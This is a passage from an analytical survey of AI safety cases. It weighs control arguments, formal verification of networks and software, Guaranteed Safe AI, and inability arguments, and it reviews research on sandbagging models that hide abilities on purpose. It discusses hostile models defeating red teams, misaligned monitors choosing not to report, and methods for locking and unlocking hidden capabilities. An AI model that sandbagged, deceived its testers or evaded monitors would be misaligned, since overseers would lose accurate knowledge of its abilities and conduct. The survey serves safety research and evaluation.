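| Model is hostile | True risk up to 5%, so the bound holds | True risk up to 60%, so the assurance is false |

The control argument was supposed to make judgements about the model's motives unnecessary, but a developer who replies that the model is probably benign is relying on one. The developer might argue that if the chance of hostility is only 2 per cent, the 60 per cent figure contributes just 1.2 per cent to the overall risk, well below the reported 5 per cent. Hostility and hidden ability are also likely to occur together, because a hostile model has a reason to hide its ability.

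The assurance can be false in the same way if the red team is less skilled than the model. Balesni and colleagues say the red team must be better than the model at defeating the safeguards, and they know of no reliable way to show that it is. They say it might be better for now because it can use information and tools that the model lacks, and because it can learn from failed attacks, while a real model would usually get caught. But the team also has to want to find flaws, which may be a problem if its members own shares in the company and each flaw delays a release.

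### Avoiding a judgement about motives

Defenders of control arguments can reply that a loose bound is reasonable to accept because the argument doesn't require knowing the model's goals. People can accept the same control argument whether they think the model is probably benign or probably scheming. Balesni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a safety case could not rely mainly on alignment, because researchers disagreed about how to make a strong argument for it and whether that was possible. Redwood Research also thinks a major advantage of conservative assumptions is that they help developers make safety arguments others can follow.

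*Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* also doubts that most of the risk lies where all these assumptions hold. It suggests that the earliest catastrophic risk might come from models that are not competent or coherent enough to fit them. A bound that holds for the most dangerous opponent should also hold for a less coherent one, but safeguards designed for the most dangerous opponent may be an inefficient way to stop the weaker one. The post's author had become less enthusiastic about conservative assumptions over the previous year, mostly because AI companies seemed unlikely to make such clear safety cases.

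Control arguments sometimes have to address motives too, because their worst-case assumption about intentions covers only the models that the developer has decided to suspect. If one AI system monitors another, the developer has to show that the monitor is reliable, which Clymer and colleagues say requires its own trustworthiness argument. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report what it sees.

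Arguments based on limited ability also stop holding as models improve. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that developers are actively trying to create many of the abilities that would invalidate DeepMind's argument. Clymer and colleagues expected that a model able to automate half of a major economy's intellectual work, measured by value, would probably have some dangerous abilities. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that inability arguments might soon stop applying. Ten months later, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 did not claim that the model was unable to do damage.

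A control argument can last longer than an inability argument, because safeguards raise the level of ability a model would need to cause a catastrophe. It stops working when the red team can no longer match the model's ability, but the developer may not notice. The red team may find no flaws because the safeguards are strong or because it is too weak to find them, and the developer would see the same result in both cases.

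An argument that will expire can still be sound today, as long as the developer replaces it in time, for example under the expiry rule that Buhl and colleagues propose. Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that AI ability will not jump far when developers add only a little more computing power and research effort. This assumption does not limit how much ability can grow in a month, because AI may speed up the research. A margin that looks like a year's progress could therefore disappear much sooner.

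### When the model could cause a catastrophe

Once a model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards, its developer has to argue that it would not. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer picks a good property, such as always following the developer's rules. The developer then claims that the model has shown this property wherever people can reliably judge its behaviour, and that it will keep the property when deployed.

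Rare failures make the second claim hard to support. A model that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 tests without a failure, but would fail about ten times in a million uses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that making individual failures rare is not enough to solve the problem in practice. It considers worst-case analysis appropriate for general guarantees, but allows that success may be possible in restricted settings.

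Clymer and colleagues suggest arranging AI systems so that several must fail at once to cause a catastrophe. If three systems each fail independently once in 1,000 times, all three will fail together once in a billion times. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance that a shared cause makes all three fail, that cause accounts for nearly all the risk. The systems might have a flaw in their common training data, or all three might be waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. The developer therefore has to list the possible shared causes and show that each is unlikely, and the list may be incomplete.

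A model may also behave differently when the work changes. Some models may try to please the people who grade them. Such a model will look honest while the graders can spot errors, but it may stop being honest when it writes a thousand pages of technical research that nobody can check properly.

When people cannot judge a piece of work, they could defer to AI advisers, provided that the advisers are at least as competent as human experts and give their honest judgement. According to Clymer and colleagues, competence should be fairly easy to observe, but honesty needs a trustworthiness argument. They suggest using trusted systems to help develop slightly stronger ones, so that no adviser has to answer questions very different from those it was tested on. Each step depends on the previous adviser having been honest.

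Shah and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a model will behave well. An incentives argument starts from how the developer trained the model, as the debate sketch does, but it is hard to show that this training covered enough of the situations the model will meet. An understanding argument would rest on an analysis of the finished model detailed enough to certify that the model produces only safe outputs, without testing every possible input. In 2025, they thought researchers were far from being able to make such an argument.

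## Proving a claim for every behaviour

An analysis that certified all of a finished model's outputs would be a kind of formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system's output has a specified property P for every input in a chosen set X. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) contrasts this with testing. A test that finds a bug shows that at least one bad input exists, whereas a proof makes a claim about every input in X, so a single mistake in its assumptions can invalidate the whole claim.

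A proof about a finished model needs no probability distribution over policies, because the file of weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and the software that runs them completely determine the policy. The proof can still leave out inputs and surroundings that matter.

### Sending ranges through a network

A neural network is a long sequence of simple steps. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In the networks that are easiest to verify, this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

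Bound propagation sends a range of values through these steps instead of a single value. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each ranging from 0 to 1.

1. A neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1. The lowest possible total is −2, when a is 0 and b is 1. The highest is 3, when a is 1 and b is 0.
2. The ReLU turns the range from −2 to 3 into a range from 0 to 3.
3. The next layer takes the ranges from all the neurons before it as its inputs and repeats the calculation.
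4. At the end, the verifier compares the ranges of the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no input in the starting set can change the answer.

This takes little more work than running the network a couple of times, and the ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic, the method above, returns a range from −1 to 1, because it keeps no record that both terms are the same x. It gets the lower end by subtracting the second term's highest value from the first term's lowest, and the upper end by subtracting the second term's lowest value from the first term's highest.

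Such cases are common in networks because thousands of neurons depend on the same inputs. The excess also grows with depth. If every layer can double the width of a range, twenty layers can make it about a million times wider, even when the actual values stay close together.

Better methods carry formulas along with the ranges. Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1. The true answer is again 0 and interval arithmetic again gives −1 to 1. On this range, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and never below the line x/2. Using the upper line for the first term and the lower line for the second gives

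y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

Swapping the lines gives y ≥ −1/2. The x now cancels, and the range is half as wide as before. The verifier can remove the remaining width by splitting the problem into two cases. When x is positive or zero, both terms equal x, and when x is negative, both are 0, so y is exactly 0 in either case.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases a proof must cover, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 300-neuron networks from an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. Their solver split a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, which let them prove properties of networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could handle.

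They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here a solution is an input that violates the specification, and checking it takes a single run of the network. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. They proved this by building networks that encode 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of short conditions.

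People often thought such problems must take exponential time because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own refutation. The number of steps the new algorithms take is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, which can still be very large. If the exponent were the square root of n, for instance, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far beyond any computer.

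Nobody can now cite the hypothesis as a reason why exact verification of networks must take exponential time. P versus NP remains open, so we don't know whether there is a method that is fast for every network. The new algorithms also don't automatically speed up a verifier. Translating a network into 3-SAT can create many logical variables for each neuron, because the formula has to represent arithmetic on the weights, and this may add more time than the better algorithm saves.

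The NP-completeness of network verification is a worst-case claim about the hardest networks anyone could build. A developer who wants a proof can instead train a network to be easy to verify.

### What a provable network gives up

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, by adding the output of bound propagation to the training objective. One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The specification required the network to classify a photograph correctly even if an attacker changed every colour value by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the full range.

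Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks against the same changes without requiring a proof, then tested them with a standard set of automated attacks.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | About 17 million | 53% | 35%, proved |
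| Bartoldson and colleagues | About 366 million | 94% | 74%, measured |

No attack within the limit can push the accuracy below the proved 35 per cent, while the measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Much of the 39-point gap reflects a real difference between the networks, because the one that was easier to verify was also worse at recognising photographs, and got nearly half of them wrong even when they were unaltered.

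A board choosing between these networks must decide whether a 35 per cent guarantee is worth more than a good record of 74 per cent. The good record is clearly worth more for a task like sorting holiday photographs. The networks are also very small compared with frontier language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Bound propagation uses little knowledge of what a network is doing. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove more by first working out how a model does its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

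Their models were tiny transformers, the design behind most language models, with a single layer and about 8,000 weights. Each received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to check them all. The models used a simple method: they gave more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and then copied the number that got the most.

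The researchers trained 151 of these models and wrote 102 proof strategies, which used the explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the trade between the length of a proof and the strength of its conclusion:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, at least | Share of errors still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.08% |
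| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 4.69% |
| Use all of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Use all of it, but bound related parts separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 65.1% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem about models of this design. If the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix those numbers. That leaves far fewer sequences to check. The third strategy needs no list of sequences because it assumes the worst about the parts of the model that seem not to matter. It takes about 67 million times less computation than checking everything, but allows more than 350 times as many errors.

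The last two rows differ because of the mistake in x − x. When two parts of the model depend on the same number, a proof that finds the worst value of each part separately may use two different values for that number, which is impossible in the actual model. Gross and colleagues moved most of the shared dependence into one of the two parts before taking the worst case. This doubled the accuracy they could prove, with about the same amount of computation.

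Even the exact figure is an average over all the sequences. An accuracy of 99.92 per cent leaves about 13,000 wrong answers, and someone worried about a single catastrophic input would need to know which sequences produce them. Checking every sequence identifies them, but the shorter proofs don't.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small unexplained errors build up. In one strategy, the researchers replaced three of a model's matrices (its tables of weights) with simpler versions. Each replacement was nearly right, and so was the combined result. But the researchers could not prove that the three errors didn't reinforce each other, so they had to assume that the errors did. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the proof established nothing useful about accuracy. The researchers suspect that there is often no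 short explanation for why such errors don't add up, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour.

Later work has mostly used the method to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that a more detailed explanation of models trained on a problem in algebra gave a tighter bound without lengthening the proof.

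Somebody still had to write each of those proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to automate the work. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features, each of which ideally stands for something a person can recognise. The proof follows the gap between this description and the model's real activity from layer to layer:

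εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible gap after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a gap, and δₗ is the new error the layer adds. Suppose every K is 2 and every δ is 0.01. After ten layers the bound is about 10, a thousand times the error each layer adds. The real gap might be tiny, because errors often cancel.

The new error is large partly because several features act on the same neuron. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature normally accounted for only 30 per cent of the features' combined effect on a neuron. The researchers could train a crosscoder that raised this to 80 per cent, but its description of the model was about 20 per cent less accurate. They obtained meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type, but the bound for a whole model was still vacuous, meaning that it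 would be true however badly the model performed.

Network verification can also help interpretability. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses it to check that a circuit agrees with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs. A circuit is a small part of a network that someone believes is responsible for a behaviour. Such a proof shows that the explanation holds for every input in the region, but someone still has to choose the region.

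### Whose attacks the set includes

Nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the photographs that show a cat. The robustness specification instead starts from photographs people have labelled and requires the model's answer to stay the same for all images close to each one. The proof therefore covers only a small neighbourhood around each labelled photograph, and a new photograph from a user's phone is almost certainly outside all of them.

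Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that real attackers rarely have a reason to stay within such neighbourhoods or to make changes too small for a person to notice. To get a banned picture past a filter, an attacker can crop it, add a border or pick another picture. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

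In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give reasons for studying worst-case changes even when there is no realistic attacker. Tests of these changes show how a system behaves under the least favourable conditions and let researchers measure progress towards human abilities. A network that fails after an invisible change is also unlikely to cope with larger ones.

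That is a good reason to research small changes, but it doesn't help a safety argument when attackers can do other things. Suppose a filter is proven to stop every attack that uses small changes, but nine attackers in ten use some other method. The largest chance of harm inside the set is then zero, and the excluded probability is 0.9. The safety argument still needs evidence about what attackers do, which is the kind of judgement the proof seemed to make unnecessary.

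### Proofs that held while systems failed

Software engineers have been proving properties of ordinary programs for decades, so there is a record of how those proofs go wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate work across several computers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the unverified code connecting the proved part to the operating system and the network, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

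A protocol can have a correct security proof and still be insecure, as a Wi-Fi flaw disclosed in 2017 showed. WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, begins with a four-message handshake in which a device and a router agree on an encryption key. Researchers had published a security proof for the handshake in 2005. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. The attack, known as KRACK, reset a counter that must never repeat under the same key, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

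The attacker never learned the key, so the researchers' proof of secrecy still held. Their mathematical model of the handshake did not include the moment when a device installs the key, so checking the proof again could not have revealed the flaw.

Recent announcements have had similar problems. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In a technical review on an Ethereum Foundation site, Gunton reports that the work established strong properties for certain parts, but also describes known limits, as well as gaps discovered only later. For this reason, Keles would abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the verified properties instead.

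### A proof for every input under 64 megabytes

Writing proofs has taken far less effort since AI systems began to do it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that developers already use to feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned each test's expected result into a specification that the program must exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and a small, separate program called the Rocq kernel checked it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash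 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks.

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs under 64 megabytes, so no amount of testing could cover them. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026), a draft by computer scientists, argues that software in general has the same problem. Testing can make systems reliable enough to sell, but it reaches only a tiny fraction of the paths a program can take, and attackers look for the others. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found hundreds of errors that earlier fuzzing had missed. In some cases Claude had to patch a library before the claim became true, so the proof applies to the patched version.

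The set is limited by more than the size of the input. The proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux in place of the real system. They don't cover faulty hardware. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different version of the standard C library. Crashes are also only one kind of failure, and a library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy the specification.

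*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows what it takes to bring the set of behaviours a proof covers closer to common use. Zellic and V12 proved a property of a complete program on an x86 processor. The text-comparison routine that the program runs at startup has 316 machine instructions on their machine, while the equivalent in Anthropic's setting has 14. Their proof still assumes one particular processor, a kernel that doesn't refuse requests for memory, and no outside interference.

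Google DeepMind has gone further towards closing the kind of gap that KRACK exposed. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the unmodified machine code of the Signal messaging protocol's reference implementation. The proofs link that code to the protocol's guarantees, for example that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a checker accepted. The result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the checker cannot verify, because they define what the proofs are about.

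To estimate the excluded probability roughly, suppose each of those 26,000 lines independently had a one in a million chance of containing a mistake that undermines the guarantee. The chance of at least one such mistake would then be about 2.6 per cent. That would be far too high for the sample objective discussed earlier, a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million, unless most such mistakes were harmless.

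Testing is one way to check a specification. OpenNET reports that, in another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a written specification of Python's rules. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences, because it shows only that the interpreter follows the specification.

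### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees from software to the effects of AI on the world. Its approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

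"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", by Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that AI may soon be at least as critical to safety as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. It proposes that developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe if its risk or ability is above some level. It also argues that systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive with systems that lack them. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its director.

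The verifier can check each plan or program that the AI proposes and block any that lacks a valid certificate, so nobody has to understand the AI's weights. The claim then covers every policy that training could have produced, including a hostile one, provided that the AI can act only through the verifier. The projects on software libraries and Signal already work this way on a small scale, with a separate program checking each proof so that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

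The comparison also shows how much harder the other two parts become outside software:

| Part | Software library | AI agent working for a company |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A processor and an operating system, which engineers designed and documented | Staff, customers, suppliers and other computer systems |
| Specification | No crash on any input under 64 megabytes | No serious harm to anyone |
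| Verifier | A small proof checker | The same proof checker |

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof guarantees something about the physical world only if its symbols describe that world accurately enough. No such description exists for a human body or a society, and nobody could measure their present state in enough detail to use one. Writing a specification is no easier. "The model never helps anyone make a weapon" is a clear goal, but whether a paragraph of chemistry helps someone depends on who reads it and what they already know.

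Supporters can answer that a useful specification may be much narrower than "no harm". An engineer can write down the highest safe dose for an insulin pump or the safe voltages on a power line, and the physics is well understood. Many valuable uses of AI might fit within such limits. The drawback, which Buhl and colleagues foresaw for safety cases in general, is that a general-purpose assistant would have to give up most of its uses.

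The world model also doesn't have to be exact if any error overestimates the danger. A model of a power grid could allow for any demand within a wide range instead of predicting the demand. But this brings back the looseness that a very wide set of hypotheses caused in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. A guardrail whose world model allowed for every possible human reaction to a sentence would probably block every sentence.

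Another idea is to replace the written specification with a slow, trusted AI system. The developer would prove that a fast model never produces an output that the slow one would reject. This could extend trust from one system to the next, but the first system would need a separate justification. Verification would also have to account for the slow system's judgement on every possible input, which could take far more compute than training the fast model. The method looks more promising for properties that are easy to satisfy by a wide margin, because a loose bound may then be good enough.

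AI could also write the specifications, as it already does in the Signal project under human guidance and subject to a person's approval. The danger is that it writes a specification that is true but trivial, such as one that accidentally allows every output. Keles points out that people used to trust verified systems partly because experts spent years on each proof and staked their reputations on it. Now that AI has multiplied the number of verified programs, by his guess perhaps a thousandfold, few of them will get that kind of attention.

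By late 2026, the three parts of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal had advanced very unevenly. Machines could write and check proofs larger than any human team would attempt. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that the bottleneck is now specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Critics had focused on those parts from the start, and making proofs easier to produce has not answered their objections.

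A developer can still use proofs in a safety argument for a large language model by applying them to the software around it. The programs that enforce a sandbox, a closed environment in which the model runs its code, are ordinary software with fairly clear specifications. If someone proves that no program inside the sandbox can read files outside it, the claim holds for every policy, however capable the model becomes, as long as the hardware behaves as assumed. The proof doesn't limit what the model can achieve by persuading the people who read its output.

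## Limiting the set by what the model can do

An inability argument excludes every behaviour the model can't carry out, so unlike a proof about a sandbox, it depends on the model's limits. Those limits are hard to establish because tests directly show only what a model can do.

### From a threat to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims until a test can settle each one.

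1. The author lists threats, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a model helps someone with no security training to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. The author picks proxy tasks, which are safe to run and call for the same skills. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.
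3. The author sets a threshold, ideally after measuring how well untrained people and apprentices do on the exercises with only a search engine. The model fails the safety test if it lifts an untrained person to the apprentice's level.
4. Testers run the exercises in more than one way. A person chatting with the model may get less out of it than an attacker who builds it into an automated agent.
5. The author shows that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and leaves a margin in case they did not.

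For the first step, developers need only test the easiest threats, because a model that can't carry those out is unlikely to manage harder ones. This shortcut is reasonable if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. But a model that writes unconvincing phishing emails might still be very good at spotting flaws in code, so the author has to justify the difficulty ranking for models as well as for people.

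The tests also cover only known kinds of attack. For attacks that nobody has thought of, the template relies on monitoring after release and on the developer's ability to withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues accept that harm could arrive faster than the response, and that a developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights.

The paper treats every claim in its template as simply true or false, and suggests that later work attach probabilities. If a case needs six claims to be true and its author is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that at least one is false is 26 per cent when the doubts are independent, and could be as high as 30 per cent otherwise. That whole chance belongs in the excluded probability. But some of the claims have no evidence behind them even in the template, including the claim that the author has thought of every important reason why a test might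 understate the model's ability.

### What a failed test shows

An inability argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do, but a test score gives only a lower bound. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too early.

The gap between the two depends on how often the tests would miss an ability that is really there. Suppose that before testing the author gives a 30 per cent chance that the model has some dangerous skill, and that a model without the skill always fails. If the tests would miss the skill in one capable model out of ten, then after a failure the chance that this model has it is

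(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4 per cent

If the tests would miss it half the time, the answer is about 18 per cent, even though the model's score is the same in both cases.

Capability elicitation aims to lower that miss rate. Testers try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work in several steps, and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of the task. For the most skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until they see no more accidental failures and extra effort brings little improvement. Independent reviewers should then read the records of individual runs.

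Limiting the set by what the model can do doesn't help much if the model is sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. By 2026 this point needed a separate argument, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August that year includes the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, looked for direct evidence of whether the model was underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), another AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether anything might make the results misleading. Evidence like this can begin to make a score usable as an upper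 bound on what the model can do, provided that the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answers and that the developer answered accurately.

### Models that hide an ability on purpose

Researchers test elicitation methods on models they have built to have a hidden ability they already know. They can't check a method on a real sandbagger because they don't know what it should score.

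Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the usual design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A fifth of the weak training examples had no password and the rest had a wrong one, so that only the right password would work. The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability in full, and could also unlock abilities hidden behind other passwords. When they had no good answers to train on and could only grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning (which rewards the better attempts) still often worked.

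In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the locks on their models' capabilities harder to break. Clever prompting recovered the hidden capabilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them on a programming task with the stronger lock. Steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on both tasks.

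In both studies the researchers knew which models were locked. AISI removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of them sandbaggers, and a second team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. One sandbagger underperformed on many kinds of task and another on only a few. The second team was supposed to flag any test on which a model scored at least 10 percentage points lower without its password.

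The second team could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the honest models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task consistently brought the sandbaggers up to full performance, whereas prompting was unreliable. But this training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been holding back.

That last problem is mild for an inability argument, which depends on how well the model could do. An honest model that improves after one training example could improve in the same way for a user who can fine-tune it. If training overstates what ordinary users could achieve, it only makes the upper bound on the model's ability looser than necessary. AISI's researchers therefore recommended that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging, even though they can't yet detect it reliably.

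Work from 2026 adds a way to reach hidden abilities without retraining. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed one component of a model's internal activity to roughly the value it has when the model answers honestly. They measured success as the share of the gap that this closed:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (honest score − locked score)

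Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, between 94 and 101 per cent of the performance lost to locking was recovered, about the same as with fine-tuning. A model that scores 80 when honest and 30 when locked would recover to a score between 77 and 80.5.

Their method also worked across subjects. After they fitted it on school science questions, it recovered hazardous knowledge that a model was withholding. This helps testers avoid writing demonstrations of how to make a weapon.

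### When fine-tuning is not enough

Fine-tuning succeeded on all eleven models in these experiments, but researchers had locked those models themselves. Even if real sandbaggers were exactly like them, this result would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a method that fails on almost a quarter of such models. The eleven models also came from only three families, so they provide less evidence than eleven independent trials would.

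Real sandbaggers would probably be different. Le and colleagues found that the component they had to change depended on whether a model came to sandbag through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For a model that began to sandbag on its own during ordinary training, it might be yet another component, and testers would have no password to check the honest score.

Le and colleagues also found that, as they moved the component towards its honest value, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value was nearly right. This is a problem for any rule that tells testers to stop once extra effort brings little improvement. When a lock works this way, effort that falls slightly short brings no improvement, and the flat results look just like those of a model at the limit of its ability. They saw this with their own method, and it may not hold for prompting or fine-tuning.

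Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations for the model to imitate, and these could be unavailable once a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them. For example, a model that can find flaws no human expert has found won't learn to reveal this ability from an average expert's examples. Goemans and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the demonstrations show a method that doesn't suit the model, although it could succeed by another that the testers never considered. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can only reward good attempts that the model actually makes. Buhl and colleagues worried in their debate sketch that a model might deliberately avoid its best strategies in training, in which case reinforcement learning couldn't reward them.

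Outside testers, unlike developers, often can't fine-tune the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its methods need access to the weights, and that anyone with that access can already recover hidden abilities by fine-tuning. The newer methods are therefore most useful as a second check by someone who can already fine-tune the model. A tester who can only send prompts can use only the technique that proved unreliable in AISI's game. The 2026 paper also warns that a bad actor could use its findings to train sandbagging that resists these methods.

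Methods that work inside the model might eventually solve the problem that honest models can improve too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for attention heads (components that move information between words) that, when altered, reveal hidden ability but barely affect the accuracy of honest models. If a method did this reliably, testers could treat a jump in the score as a sign of sandbagging, though the method would still have been tried only on models that researchers had locked or told to underperform.

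### Whose skill the testers have to match

Perfect elicitation isn't always necessary. If the attacker is a teenager, it doesn't matter what a government laboratory could get out of the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore base the effort required of testers on the attacker in each threat.

The European Union took a similar approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, such as fine-tuning, prompting, tools and extra computing time. They also agree to minimise the risk of missing an ability and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. Where people might misuse the model, testers must elicit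 its abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers realistically could. The elicitation must also match the way the model will be used, so a company that plans to sell a model with a browser and a code editor must test it with them.

Using the misuser as the measure requires the same judgement of plausibility, because someone has to decide how skilled an attacker the claim covers. For the most skilled attackers, the rule may be impossible to follow. A state may own a private collection of software flaws that would make far better training examples than any the developer has, and Goemans and colleagues can suggest only a more cautious threshold for such cases. When the danger is the model's own conduct, there is no misuser to match, and the developer has to rely on the code's separate requirement about deception.

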